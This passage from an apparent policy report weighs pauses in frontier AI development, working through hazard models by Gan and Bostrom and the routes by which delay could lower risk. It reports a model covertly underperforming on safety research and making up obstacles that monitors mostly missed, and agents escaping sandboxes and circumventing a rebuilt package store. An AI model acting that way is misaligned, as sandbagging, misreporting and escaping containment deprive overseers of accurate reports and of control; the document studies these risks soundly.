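The most careful outside examination of the employees' statement came in August from Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They found three claims in it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. Their evidence for the first claim already looks cautious, because they had AI time horizons doubling every 7 months, while METR's November estimate was every 3.6 months.

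Fist and Khan measure the risks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos because its jump in hacking ability alarmed both government and industry. They write that if AI automated its own development, jumps of that size might come every week or even every day. Dangers would arrive sooner, and people would oversee less of the work. Faster progress would also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those that everyone else has.

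Pacing could help even without a scientific breakthrough. For example, a team that takes a month to adapt its monitoring to each new model can keep up if models arrive every quarter, but it falls further behind each week if they arrive weekly. A slower pace of new models would help this team even if it never learned to work faster.

Fist and Khan recommend preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, but they don't conclude that companies should slow down now. They think that compute, data or diminishing returns might hold AI progress to its present speed, and they point out that a slowdown would postpone cures and other benefits. They add that with good preparation, AI capabilities might safely advance faster than they do today.

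### How time could turn into safety

The proposals between them contain five routes from delay to lower risk.

| Route | Chain of steps | What has to be true | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | Researchers study current models, find out why they misbehave, and correct how companies train the next ones | Later models share the faults, and companies adopt the corrections | Each new model misbehaves in the old ways, or in ways nobody predicted |
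| Testing | Evaluators build better tests, detect a dangerous model, and the company holds it back | Models cannot recognise and game the tests, and someone has the power to act on a bad result | Incidents reveal behaviour that the tests missed |
| Cyber and biological defences | Defenders find weaknesses with current models and repair them before attackers get stronger ones | Repair is possible and outpaces discovery | The backlog of known weaknesses grows |
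| Laws and institutions | A legislature passes rules, an agency hires experts, and companies change what they do | The delay outlasts the legislative process | The pause is nearly over and the agency has no staff |
| Security against theft | Engineers rebuild systems, testers attack them, and thieves can no longer take the model | Security improves faster than attackers do | Hired attackers still get in |

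The table lists conditions because every route can fail even if people work hard at it. A drafter could require progress reports every few months on the conditions in the right-hand column. These reports would show whether the pause was achieving anything while it was still in effect.

### What alignment research has done with its time

Amodei makes the best-known argument that the time would be well spent. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Fist and Khan add evidence that AI can do some of this research. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose and test their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. The trial was small, with two researchers and one problem, and the problem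 must have been one where the results could be scored. Much of alignment can't yet be scored, including whether a model would betray its developers once it could get away with it.

Interpretability research has had mixed results. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would shift its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The team had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors that rely on such tools, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

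This history is evidence that more time does not automatically improve safety, since a strong team spent years on its most ambitious goal without reaching it. It also shows that researchers can fall back on more modest and useful work. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to cause a delay of about two months, a ninth of the 18 months that Lindsey's team allows for its more practical projects.

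Companies hope to get around this by having AI do safety research much faster than people could. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that plan. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and making up obstacles. When researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items if the work appeared to be capabilities research and about 10% if it appeared to be safety research. It did not disclose that it was underperforming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

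If the same ratio held for all safety research, which nobody has shown, a year of Astra's work would be worth seven and a half months. The larger problem is that people might believe they had the full year. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and thought an open refusal would often have been justified. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not find the exact cause.

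The same study is also good evidence for Amodei's position. Researchers found a frontier model quietly doing poor work, measured how much worse the work was, and traced the change to a stage of training. Nobody could have done this with GPT-4. Researchers would have to use a pause to find out whether a few more months is enough to identify the cause and then fix it.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the best available check on how much protection past safety work has provided. Anthropic had claimed that in July the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR also thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

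In terms of r(C, S), the risk was low because C was low, which is an argument for holding C where it is. The outlook for S is discouraging, because capabilities have kept rising and the protection meant to keep risk low as they rose was not yet strong enough to rely on.

Amodei and Lifland reach different conclusions about how much time is needed, but both could be right about the next two years. Amodei claimed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Cutting a risk from 20% to 10%, for example, would greatly reduce it without making it very small.

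They differ more deeply about where the danger comes from. If most failures are mistakes that careful engineers could have avoided, a few months of repairs can remove a good deal of risk. The repairs OpenAI made during its summer halt took time and attention but no new theory. If instead nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model trustworthy, such repairs do not reduce the main danger, and a short pause ends before researchers can learn how. The Hugging Face break-in involved both problems. Agents got out through a badly sealed system, which engineers can repair, but better seals would not have removed the agents' tendency to cheat.

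Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish statistician who signed the 2023 letter, takes the pessimistic side in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He had first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but he changed the figure to 85 after reading that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period.

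Häggström does not say so, but the picture helps explain why a full pause, like a slowdown, needs an account of how researchers will come to foresee dangers better. Slowing down helps a driver in fog who can see a little way ahead, because a slower car stops in a shorter distance, but a driver who can see nothing just goes over the edge later. Stopping keeps the driver safe for as long as the car stands still, but he can drive on safely only once the fog has lifted.

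### Whether researchers need newer models to learn from

In her 2023 debate essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would prolong uncertainty about alignment. She wrote that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thought the results ranged from useless to harmful, because they left the field with misleading ideas that were hard to abandon. Progress came once researchers had large language models, which they could train with human ratings to be helpful and mostly harmless. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, with plausible speculation becoming accepted belief because nobody had the evidence to refute it.

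She also thought that governments enforcing a pause would want to approve safety experiments in case the experiments improved capabilities, which would slow the research the governments meant to help. The Sanders–Casar bill's halt to fine-tuning large models shows that she correctly predicted a drafting problem.

Among her critics, Daniel Filan defended some of the older theory. He thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Belrose held up as a failure, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes questioned what the newer methods had achieved. They suggested that a model trained to say nice things might only be behaving well towards people who have power over it, while keeping different aims. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of alignment. A further reply is that the failure of the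 old theories doesn't make the new experiments a success, since both could fail if the problem is hard enough.

Alexander found that this last dispute ended unresolved, and the Astra study helps only a little to settle it. In the study, the model appeared to behave acceptably while doing worse work, which is roughly what Belrose's critics feared. But Astra seems to have acted on ethical doubts, and no one has shown that it had a hidden plan.

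Belrose was largely right that researchers needed advanced models in 2023, and Amodei gives much the same reason for rejecting a pause then. Her argument is weaker against a pause now, because researchers already have models that hack, cheat and hide things, and they are far from finished studying them. A well-drafted pause on building new models would let researchers keep using the existing ones.

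The argument still has some force. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between safety and capabilities work, so OpenAI's researchers could have studied it for years without seeing this fault if the company had stopped there. Some faults appear only at the next level of capability, so part of the research has to wait for the next model, and building that model increases the danger. This favours advancing in small steps, with a long stop after each, over stopping once for a long time. A surgical pause takes the same approach but with only one stop, made as late as its designers are willing to risk.

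### Testing, defences, laws and security

The other routes depend less on new science about AI minds, and some of them run on the calendar.

More time would help evaluators, who must now test one model while the company trains the next. But better testing lowers the risk only if a bad result stops a model's development or release. Mowshowitz notes that the major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them too, but he doubts that either practice constrains them. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators into their offices, but he judges that the evaluators did not get an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Testing can even create danger, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A pause that gives evaluators more time should therefore also make someone responsible for acting on what they find.

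The clearest way delay could lower risk is by giving defenders against hacking more time to find and repair weaknesses, using the models they already have, before a stronger model arrives. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Attackers can also use today's models during a pause, so defenders gain only if they repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. The updates also have to be installed, so a hospital that installs none would not benefit from a six-month delay.

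Biological threats are harder to defend against. Fist and Khan describe research in which current AI models design working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about complicated laboratory procedures. They suspect attackers have a lasting advantage here, because people may be unable to develop and distribute defences in time. Their examples of defences are strong protective equipment and safeguards in the AI models. The economist Noah Smith, introducing their analysis on his blog, adds better security around biological laboratories.

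Factories can make protective equipment, and laboratories can tighten their security, without anyone building a better AI model. Belrose's objection does not apply to these measures, and a year's delay could change S by a known amount. But if no government is buying the equipment when the pause begins, the pause does not by itself cause anyone to buy it.

Making laws also takes time, usually more than the proposed delays would allow. One of Aaronson's readers thought an 18-month pause would be better than a six-month one, because it would be long enough for a government to write sensible rules and short enough to force it to finish. The same reader doubted that American institutions could do this at all. A regulatory pause avoids this problem by lasting until the agency is ready, but it lets politicians control when the pause ends.

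Alexander's argument for that route is that regulators usually fail by being too strict. By his account, the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, largely because almost nobody could build a nuclear plant. That is a bad trade-off for an ordinary technology, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone might accept it. The analogy assumes that inspectors can recognise a dangerous AI model as reliably as a dangerous reactor, and strictness does not help if a model can deceive them.

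The Future of Life Institute points to a more encouraging precedent, the recombinant DNA research of the 1970s. Scientists halted some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, wrote rules, and went on to make great progress. They could write the rules quickly because they had a method, which was to match the laboratory containment to the danger they expected from each experiment. Frontier AI has no equivalent, as the trouble with safety cases shows, so researchers would have to develop a method during a pause before anyone could write the rules.

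A halt could improve security against theft by giving engineers a chance to rebuild systems that they cannot easily take apart while thousands of training jobs are running. Theft matters to every other way a delay could lower risk, because a thief can run a stolen model without any of its safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the company's rebuilt package store within days, which shows that hasty repairs can fail. Someone judging a pause should ask who will test the rebuilt systems by attacking them before the company restarts, and whether a successful attack would postpone the restart.

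### Postponement and keeping options open

Two further defences of delay do not depend on any claim about research. One is that a later catastrophe is better than an earlier one. If a new model has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people on the day it arrives, postponing it by six months saves an expected 400 million years of life (10% × 8 billion × 0.5), even if nobody uses the time for anything.

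But postponing the model also postpones its benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 30 million people die every six months. If AI would have saved half of them and given each another 20 years, the delay would lose 300 million years of life, or 270 million after allowing for the 10% chance that the model kills everyone first. On these made-up figures the pause is worth having, but it would not be if the chance of catastrophe were below about 7%.

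This argument may establish less than its supporters want, because the delay makes a catastrophe less likely this year without changing the chance that one ever happens. If that chance stays at 10%, the same calculation would justify another pause in six months, and another after that. Aaronson raised this problem when he asked whether the precautionary principle would apply for ever. Alexander thinks a permanent stop would be worse than the risk. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but thought that without AI, extinction or steep decline within a century was more likely than not, with engineered diseases the most likely cause. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

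The other defence is that waiting keeps options open. A company that has held back a model can release it next year, whereas nobody can take back a model that has escaped. Economists would value the wait at roughly

q × p × L − c

where p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe, L is the loss if it did, q is the chance that waiting reveals the danger to someone who then stops, and c is the cost of waiting. With q at zero, waiting is a pure cost. So this defence does not fully escape the original objection. It needs no cure for misalignment, but it does need people to learn something during the delay and be willing to act on it. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would notice, which is to say that he doubts q is large.

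Keeping the option to pause requires less sacrifice than pausing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees asked only for the means to slow down later, which people who disagree about the danger can all support. Their argument justifies training auditors and testing ways to check on companies now, but it gives no reason to stop any particular training run. Pausing early can also make it harder to pause later. A company that uses up its lead over careless rivals by pausing in 2027 no longer has that lead in 2028, when its researchers may have better models to study and more reason to stop.

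## Working out when a pause lowers risk and when it raises it

A pause keeps the current best models in use for longer. If those models are dangerous, each month of the pause adds risk. The pause lowers overall risk only if people use the time to reduce the risk from later models by more than the wait adds.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan built a mathematical model to weigh the ways a pause lowers risk against the ways it raises it. The model covers frontier development through the takeoff period, which starts once AI fully automates software engineering. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

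### Hazard and probability

The *hazard* is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the sum of the hazard over all the months. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.

The probability of a catastrophe during that year is slightly below 12%, because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. The formula is

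probability = 1 − e^(−H)

which gives 11.3%. The difference grows with H. An H of 1.386 means a probability of 75%, and doubling H raises the probability to 94%. It is easiest to do the sums with H, which simply adds up over time, and to convert to a probability at the end.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger. *State hazard* grows with the time spent at a given level of capability, since the longer people run a model, the more chances it has to escape control. *Step hazard* comes with each advance to a higher level, since nobody yet knows how the new model will behave.

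Suppose a model's state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step to its successor carries a hazard of 0.08. If the company takes that step after three months, H is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, a probability of 10.4%. If it waits six months and learns nothing, H is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, or 13.1%. Slowing down raises the risk here because the company spends longer with a dangerous model and then takes the same step.

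Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. If any risky technology already exists, stagnation is not safe. Growth can bring forward technical solutions to existing dangers, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high. A December 2024 version of the paper adds that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and that it usually raises risk only if policy fails badly or if speed itself adds to the danger.

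This argument works well against the view that a halt is the safe default, but less well against a pause that moves researchers and chips into safety work. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one quantity that grows faster or slower, whereas a regulator can hold back one kind of research and expand another.

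Their exception about speed also matters, because the example above treated the step as equally dangerous at either pace. If haste causes mistakes, taking twice as long might halve the step's hazard to 0.04. H would then be 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, a probability of 9.5%, lower than at the faster pace. A slower pace could therefore reduce the risk even if researchers discovered nothing new. Nobody has measured how strongly the danger of a step depends on speed, and Gan assumes for the main results that it doesn't.

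### What a month of pause is worth

To calculate when a pause lowers risk, Gan adds a stock of safety knowledge that lowers every later hazard, whether it comes from a state or a step. Let m, the *safety productivity* of research, be the amount that a month of research adds to this stock. Each month of research then multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), so if m is 0.1, a month removes about 9.5% of it.

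Two more quantities describe the moment when the pause begins. The hazard of standing still, w, is the current model's state hazard per month. The hazard still ahead, A, is all the cumulative hazard, from states and steps, between now and the end of the takeoff period if nobody pauses. Suppose the company pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done, only a month later. The wait adds w to the cumulative hazard. The month's research removes a fraction of about m from everything still ahead, which saves mA. The net value of the month is therefore

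v = mA − w

If v is positive, the pause lowers the risk. Step hazard counts only toward the benefit, because the company takes no steps while it waits and its later steps become safer.

The calculation for a longer pause needs a small correction, because the research also makes the current model safer and so the hazard of pausing falls as the pause goes on. A pause of n months lowers H by v times the number of effective months, which Gan takes to be (1 − e^(−mn))/m.

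If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and v is −w, so a pause of n months adds n × w to the cumulative hazard and has no benefit. This holds only if the company afterwards follows the same path at the same speed, and it may go faster if it accumulated chips during the pause.

### From 75% to 40%

To put numbers into the formula, Gan used the AI Futures Project's judgements of a 75% risk in an 18-month takeoff at full speed and about 40% with regulation by safety case. The 75% risk makes A 1.386 at the start of the takeoff. He assumed that the danger rises steeply with capability and that half of it is state hazard, which makes w only 0.00235 a month at the start. He also assumed that regulation by safety case would have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start. He calculated that for such a pause to lower the risk to 40%, m must be 0.0861, meaning that each month of safety research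 removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

With these numbers the value of the first month is

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117

A twelve-month pause counts as 7.48 effective months, so it lowers H by 7.48 × 0.117 ≈ 0.875, from 1.386 to about 0.511. An H of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40%.

Gan chose m to produce the 40%, so the calculation cannot confirm that figure. It does show how quickly someone who accepts both judgements must believe safety research reduces danger. At 8.3% a month, researchers would halve the remaining danger about every eight months, including the danger from models that nobody has built yet. The mixed record of alignment research so far does not rule out that rate, but nobody has measured what percentage of the remaining danger safety research removes each month.

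The formula gives quite different results if research is less productive. The table varies only m, with the full-speed risk still at 75% and the 12-month pause still at the start.

| Later hazard removed by a month of research | m | H after the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (twice the fitted m) | 0.172 | 0.187 | 17% |
| 8.3% (fitted) | 0.0861 | 0.511 | 40% |
| 4.2% (half) | 0.0431 | 0.849 | 57% |
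| 2.1% (a quarter) | 0.0215 | 1.096 | 67% |
| 0.9% (a tenth) | 0.0086 | 1.277 | 72% |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.414 | 76% |

A pause at the start of the takeoff can easily waste a year, but in this scenario it is hardly dangerous. Even if researchers learn nothing, it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, because the first model is nearly harmless. The pause lowers the risk whenever m is above w/A, which is about 0.0017, a fiftieth of m's fitted value.

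Many people think 75% is far too high, and Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. A lower total reduces A and w in the same proportion, so it does not change whether v is positive. With the fitted m, the same pause would cut a 10% risk to 3.8%. People who disagree about the size of the danger can therefore agree that a particular pause would lower it, if they agree on m and on when the danger arrives. They may still disagree about whether the reduction justifies the pause.

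### Why a late pause can raise the risk

In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months, and three quarters of the total comes in roughly the last three months. A month of pause is worth less later in the takeoff, because the current model is more dangerous by then and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

When a pause stops helping depends on how the company uses its compute. If all of it goes to serving customers, researchers learn at half their usual rate and a pause has negative value from month 14.8. If the company keeps its usual safety share of 5%, a pause has negative value from month 15.9. If it moves all its capabilities compute into safety research, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast as usual. The first month of a pause is worth 0.255 instead of 0.117, and a pause has positive value until month 16.7.

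After that, a pause can raise the risk. Just before the end, the hazard during a pause is about 0.6 a month, so pausing for a month then would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 86%.

This part of the result depends on Gan's assumption that the dangerous model keeps running during the pause. If the company also took the model out of use, or let only a few researchers run it in isolation, w would fall and a late pause could be worthwhile again. Anyone drafting a pause that might begin late should therefore consider limiting the use of the newest models. The result also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If powerful AI stays dangerous for years afterwards, a late pause has much more risk left to reduce.

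No regulator will have a calendar that shows month 15, which is a practical reason to err on the early side.

### Learning first or waiting for better models

Gan also tested the idea behind the surgical pause, that it is better to pause later, when there are more advanced models to study. In his test, a company pauses for 12 months, moves its capabilities compute to safety research, and then follows the rest of its original path. If this research is equally productive at every stage, pausing immediately is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

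Stronger models alone do not justify delaying a pause. When Gan assumed that safety research would become three times as productive over the takeoff, an immediate pause was still best. When he instead kept productivity constant and assumed that half of early knowledge would be useless by the end, the best start moved to month 2.1, with almost no gain over pausing at once. A long wait helped only when he combined both assumptions. The best start was then month 9.2, which left a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

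Waiting gains so little because what the company learns in an early pause lowers the risk at every later step, while a late pause can't reduce the risk the company has already run. The case for waiting is stronger if takeoff is slower. In a 36-month takeoff with both changes, the best time to start is month 26.1, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about six points more than pausing at once.

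In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they deploy it fully. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. Progress might be very fast for weeks to months and fairly fast for perhaps another year, then slow as the easy problems run out. The best pause in his models often lasts months or a few years.

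Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about when the danger arises. Bostrom thinks most of it comes at launch, so developers can hold a finished system and study it at little risk or, in Gan's terms, w stays low while m becomes high. Gan thinks the danger runs through the whole development process, so a very capable model is already dangerous while its developers hold it back. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for Gan's view, since it came from models in internal testing. Bostrom's view would be stronger if developers could reliably isolate a system, and a company that plans to pause late should have to show that it can do this.

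Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire in ways that no simple formula captures. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Badly written rules may fill safety researchers' time with paperwork. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there would be less openness and less attention to alignment.

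### Promising both low risk and a short delay

A government may want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind a rival's. Gan calculated how productive safety research must be for the government to keep both promises. He set the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and required every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late.

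The final model in his scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety and research is as productive as the fitted value, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, no rule can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and meet the deadline if research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value.

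Even 57% may not be enough, because the company also needs compute to develop its models. Gan shows that 69% is enough if the company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the original development path and puts all its spare compute into safety. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. He does not know whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%. If half of early knowledge stops applying to later models, Gan's plan needs slightly more than the full fitted productivity.

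The two promises are compatible only if a company's usual safety effort removes at least 4.8% of all later danger each month, and Gan's solution keeps both only if that effort removes at least 5.8%. A government that cannot rule out a lower figure should not make both promises. This is a strong argument for paying researchers to measure how much their work reduces risk and to test whether methods that work on one model still work on the next.

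### Which rules fail when safety research is weak

Gan also compared several of the rules the AI Futures Project proposed. He set each one to delay some level of capability by up to a year, except one that moves compute from customers to safety without slowing development. The table shows how many percentage points each rule changes the probability of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | None |
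|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with capabilities compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Waiting period before using new models in research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | Impossible to meet |
| More safety compute taken from customers, no slowdown | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

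The two pauses lower the risk slightly even when research achieves nothing, because compute keeps growing while the company waits, and the company then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. That benefit would disappear if a fast restart were itself dangerous.

The waiting period does badly in this scenario because it slows development most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when the current model is most dangerous. Supporters like the waiting period because of this timing, but if researchers are making little progress on safety, the extra months mostly prolong exposure to the current model's risks. This result should not count too heavily against Amodei's proposal. Gan's waiting period is 21 months in the main scenario, compared with 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan, and Gan's model leaves out any benefit from keeping new AI models away from research they might sabotage.

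The failure of the risk ceiling is more surprising. When research is weak, the company has to slow down sharply to stay under the limit, and a low monthly hazard can still add up to a large total. A hazard of 0.05 a month for 50 months gives an H of 2.5, or a 92% chance of catastrophe. A law with a monthly ceiling should therefore also limit cumulative risk, as Gan suggests. His ceiling slows the company only when it reaches the limit, and a company that began its safety work earlier would do better.

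Minimum shares and early pauses do well because they move compute into safety research while the models are still fairly harmless. Gan repeated the comparison with ten sets of assumptions about safety research, and these two rules lowered the risk in all of them, though in all ten the research achieves at least something.

### Setting a limit that changes with the evidence

All of these rules have to work before anyone knows m. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how to regulate a company that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. In their model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

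They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. The limit caps how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date, and the regulator moves the cap as new evidence arrives. The company may go as slowly as it likes below the cap, without any tax or reward. A company that goes slower usually does so because bad news may be coming, and its caution benefits everyone else too. With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is also the only rule of its kind that the regulator would still want to follow later, so it does not depend on a promise that a future government might break.

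Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof supports a limit that responds to evidence over a pause of fixed length, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. To set it, the regulator would have to work out the best path for society from what it knows, which again depends on how fast people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that the same kind of rule remains best for a technology that people gradually make safer.

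Bostrom finds a similar advantage in one of his models. The developers do not know at first how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time their work has reduced the danger by another 20%. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which works better than launching on any date fixed in advance. He assumes that the tests are crude but that the system cannot game them. A system that could game them would pass early, and the advantage would be lost.

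### What a pause costs

Bostrom's main concern is the people who would die during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, but would have 1,400 if they had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On that assumption, launching superintelligence at once gives people a longer life on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

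The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. Bostrom's simplest answer for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(d₀ + r)/(d₀ − d₁)]

where p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and d₀ and d₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, developers should launch immediately.

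If p is 50% and safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, the best delay is 7.3 years. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, the work is soon done and the best delay is 1.7 years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, and the best delay under the formula is zero. As in Gan's model, the answer depends largely on how productive safety research is. But Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as the harm of waiting, whereas Gan counts the danger from existing AI.

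The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile at his rate only when the initial risk is above about 10%. At the actual death rate, the threshold is about 3%.

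Most of Bostrom's critics object instead to the moral standpoint of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only the interests of people alive now. Readers on the forum LessWrong replied that living people also care about their children and about whether humanity has a future, and that some outcomes could be worse than death. Bostrom answered that people care about their parents too, which favours going faster, and that he would not endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics. Häggström was harsher, describing the paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The choice of standpoint greatly affects the conclusion. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003.

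Even counting only people alive today, we can roughly test whether a pause would save lives. Suppose that loss of control would kill everyone and that successful AI would immediately end ordinary deaths. A year's delay would then allow up to 62 million deaths among about 8 billion people, so it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If the full-speed risk is 75%, Gan's early pause easily exceeds this threshold, even if research is only a tenth as productive as the fitted value. If the full-speed risk is 10%, the same pause with the same weak research lowers the risk by about 0.75 points and saves roughly as many lives as it loses.

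The people who decide whether to launch may not use any such test. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier calculation of the same kind, Damon Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors would accept even higher risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. For example, a company that has halved the danger may decide to launch sooner.

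Customers also lose, because they have less computing power now and wait longer for better models. Gan measures the loss as a share of the value they would have received at full speed. In his solution at 69% productivity, the company serves nobody until month 30, so customers lose all of that value over the first two years and 13% of it over five. If the government could be sure that research was at least as productive as the fitted value, the version with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of safety research before development resumed. Customers would then lose 4.1% over five years, but still about half over the first two. Hospitals and businesses that rely on AI every day could hardly accept two years without it, so a real pause would need to keep some compute for them.

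Part of the benefit may not require a pause. In his companion paper, Gan tests moving compute from customers to safety research while capabilities research continues at full speed. When most of the extra safety work is done early, this cuts a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. For the same loss of services, the best rule he tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

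That result is awkward for supporters of a pause, but it depends on whether customers can immediately use all the compute that capabilities research releases when the takeoff ends. If they can, slowing research hurts them a lot, because it delays both the better models and the extra compute. If they can't, slowing research is the less harmful way to free up compute for safety. The result also depends on how the company already divides its compute. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. He finds that such a company should take the extra compute for safety from capabilities research, even if customers could use everything released when the takeoff ends.

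## Allowing for companies and countries that do not stop

A pause holds back the frontier only while the developers who have stopped are still ahead. If others carry on and overtake them, the best model will come from a developer who never agreed to stop. The useful length of a pause therefore depends on who takes part.

| Who stops | Time before the nearest outsider catches up | Who leads after that |
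|---|---|---|
| One company | Weeks to a few months | Another American company |
| All American companies | Six months to a year | A Chinese company |
| The United States and China | Perhaps two years | A company in a third country |
| Every country | As long as inspectors can catch cheats | Nobody, unless someone cheats |

The first two estimates start from measured gaps between models. The last two are judgements with little data behind them.

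### One company

Positions at the frontier change quickly. The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. A leading company that stopped for two months could expect a similar fall.

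A pause by one company mostly changes who leads. If the most careful company stops, a less careful one takes its place, and frontier research advances almost as fast as before.

Some companies have allowed for this pressure in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic kept a similar right in its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, arguing that it would add little to a danger that a careless rival had already created.

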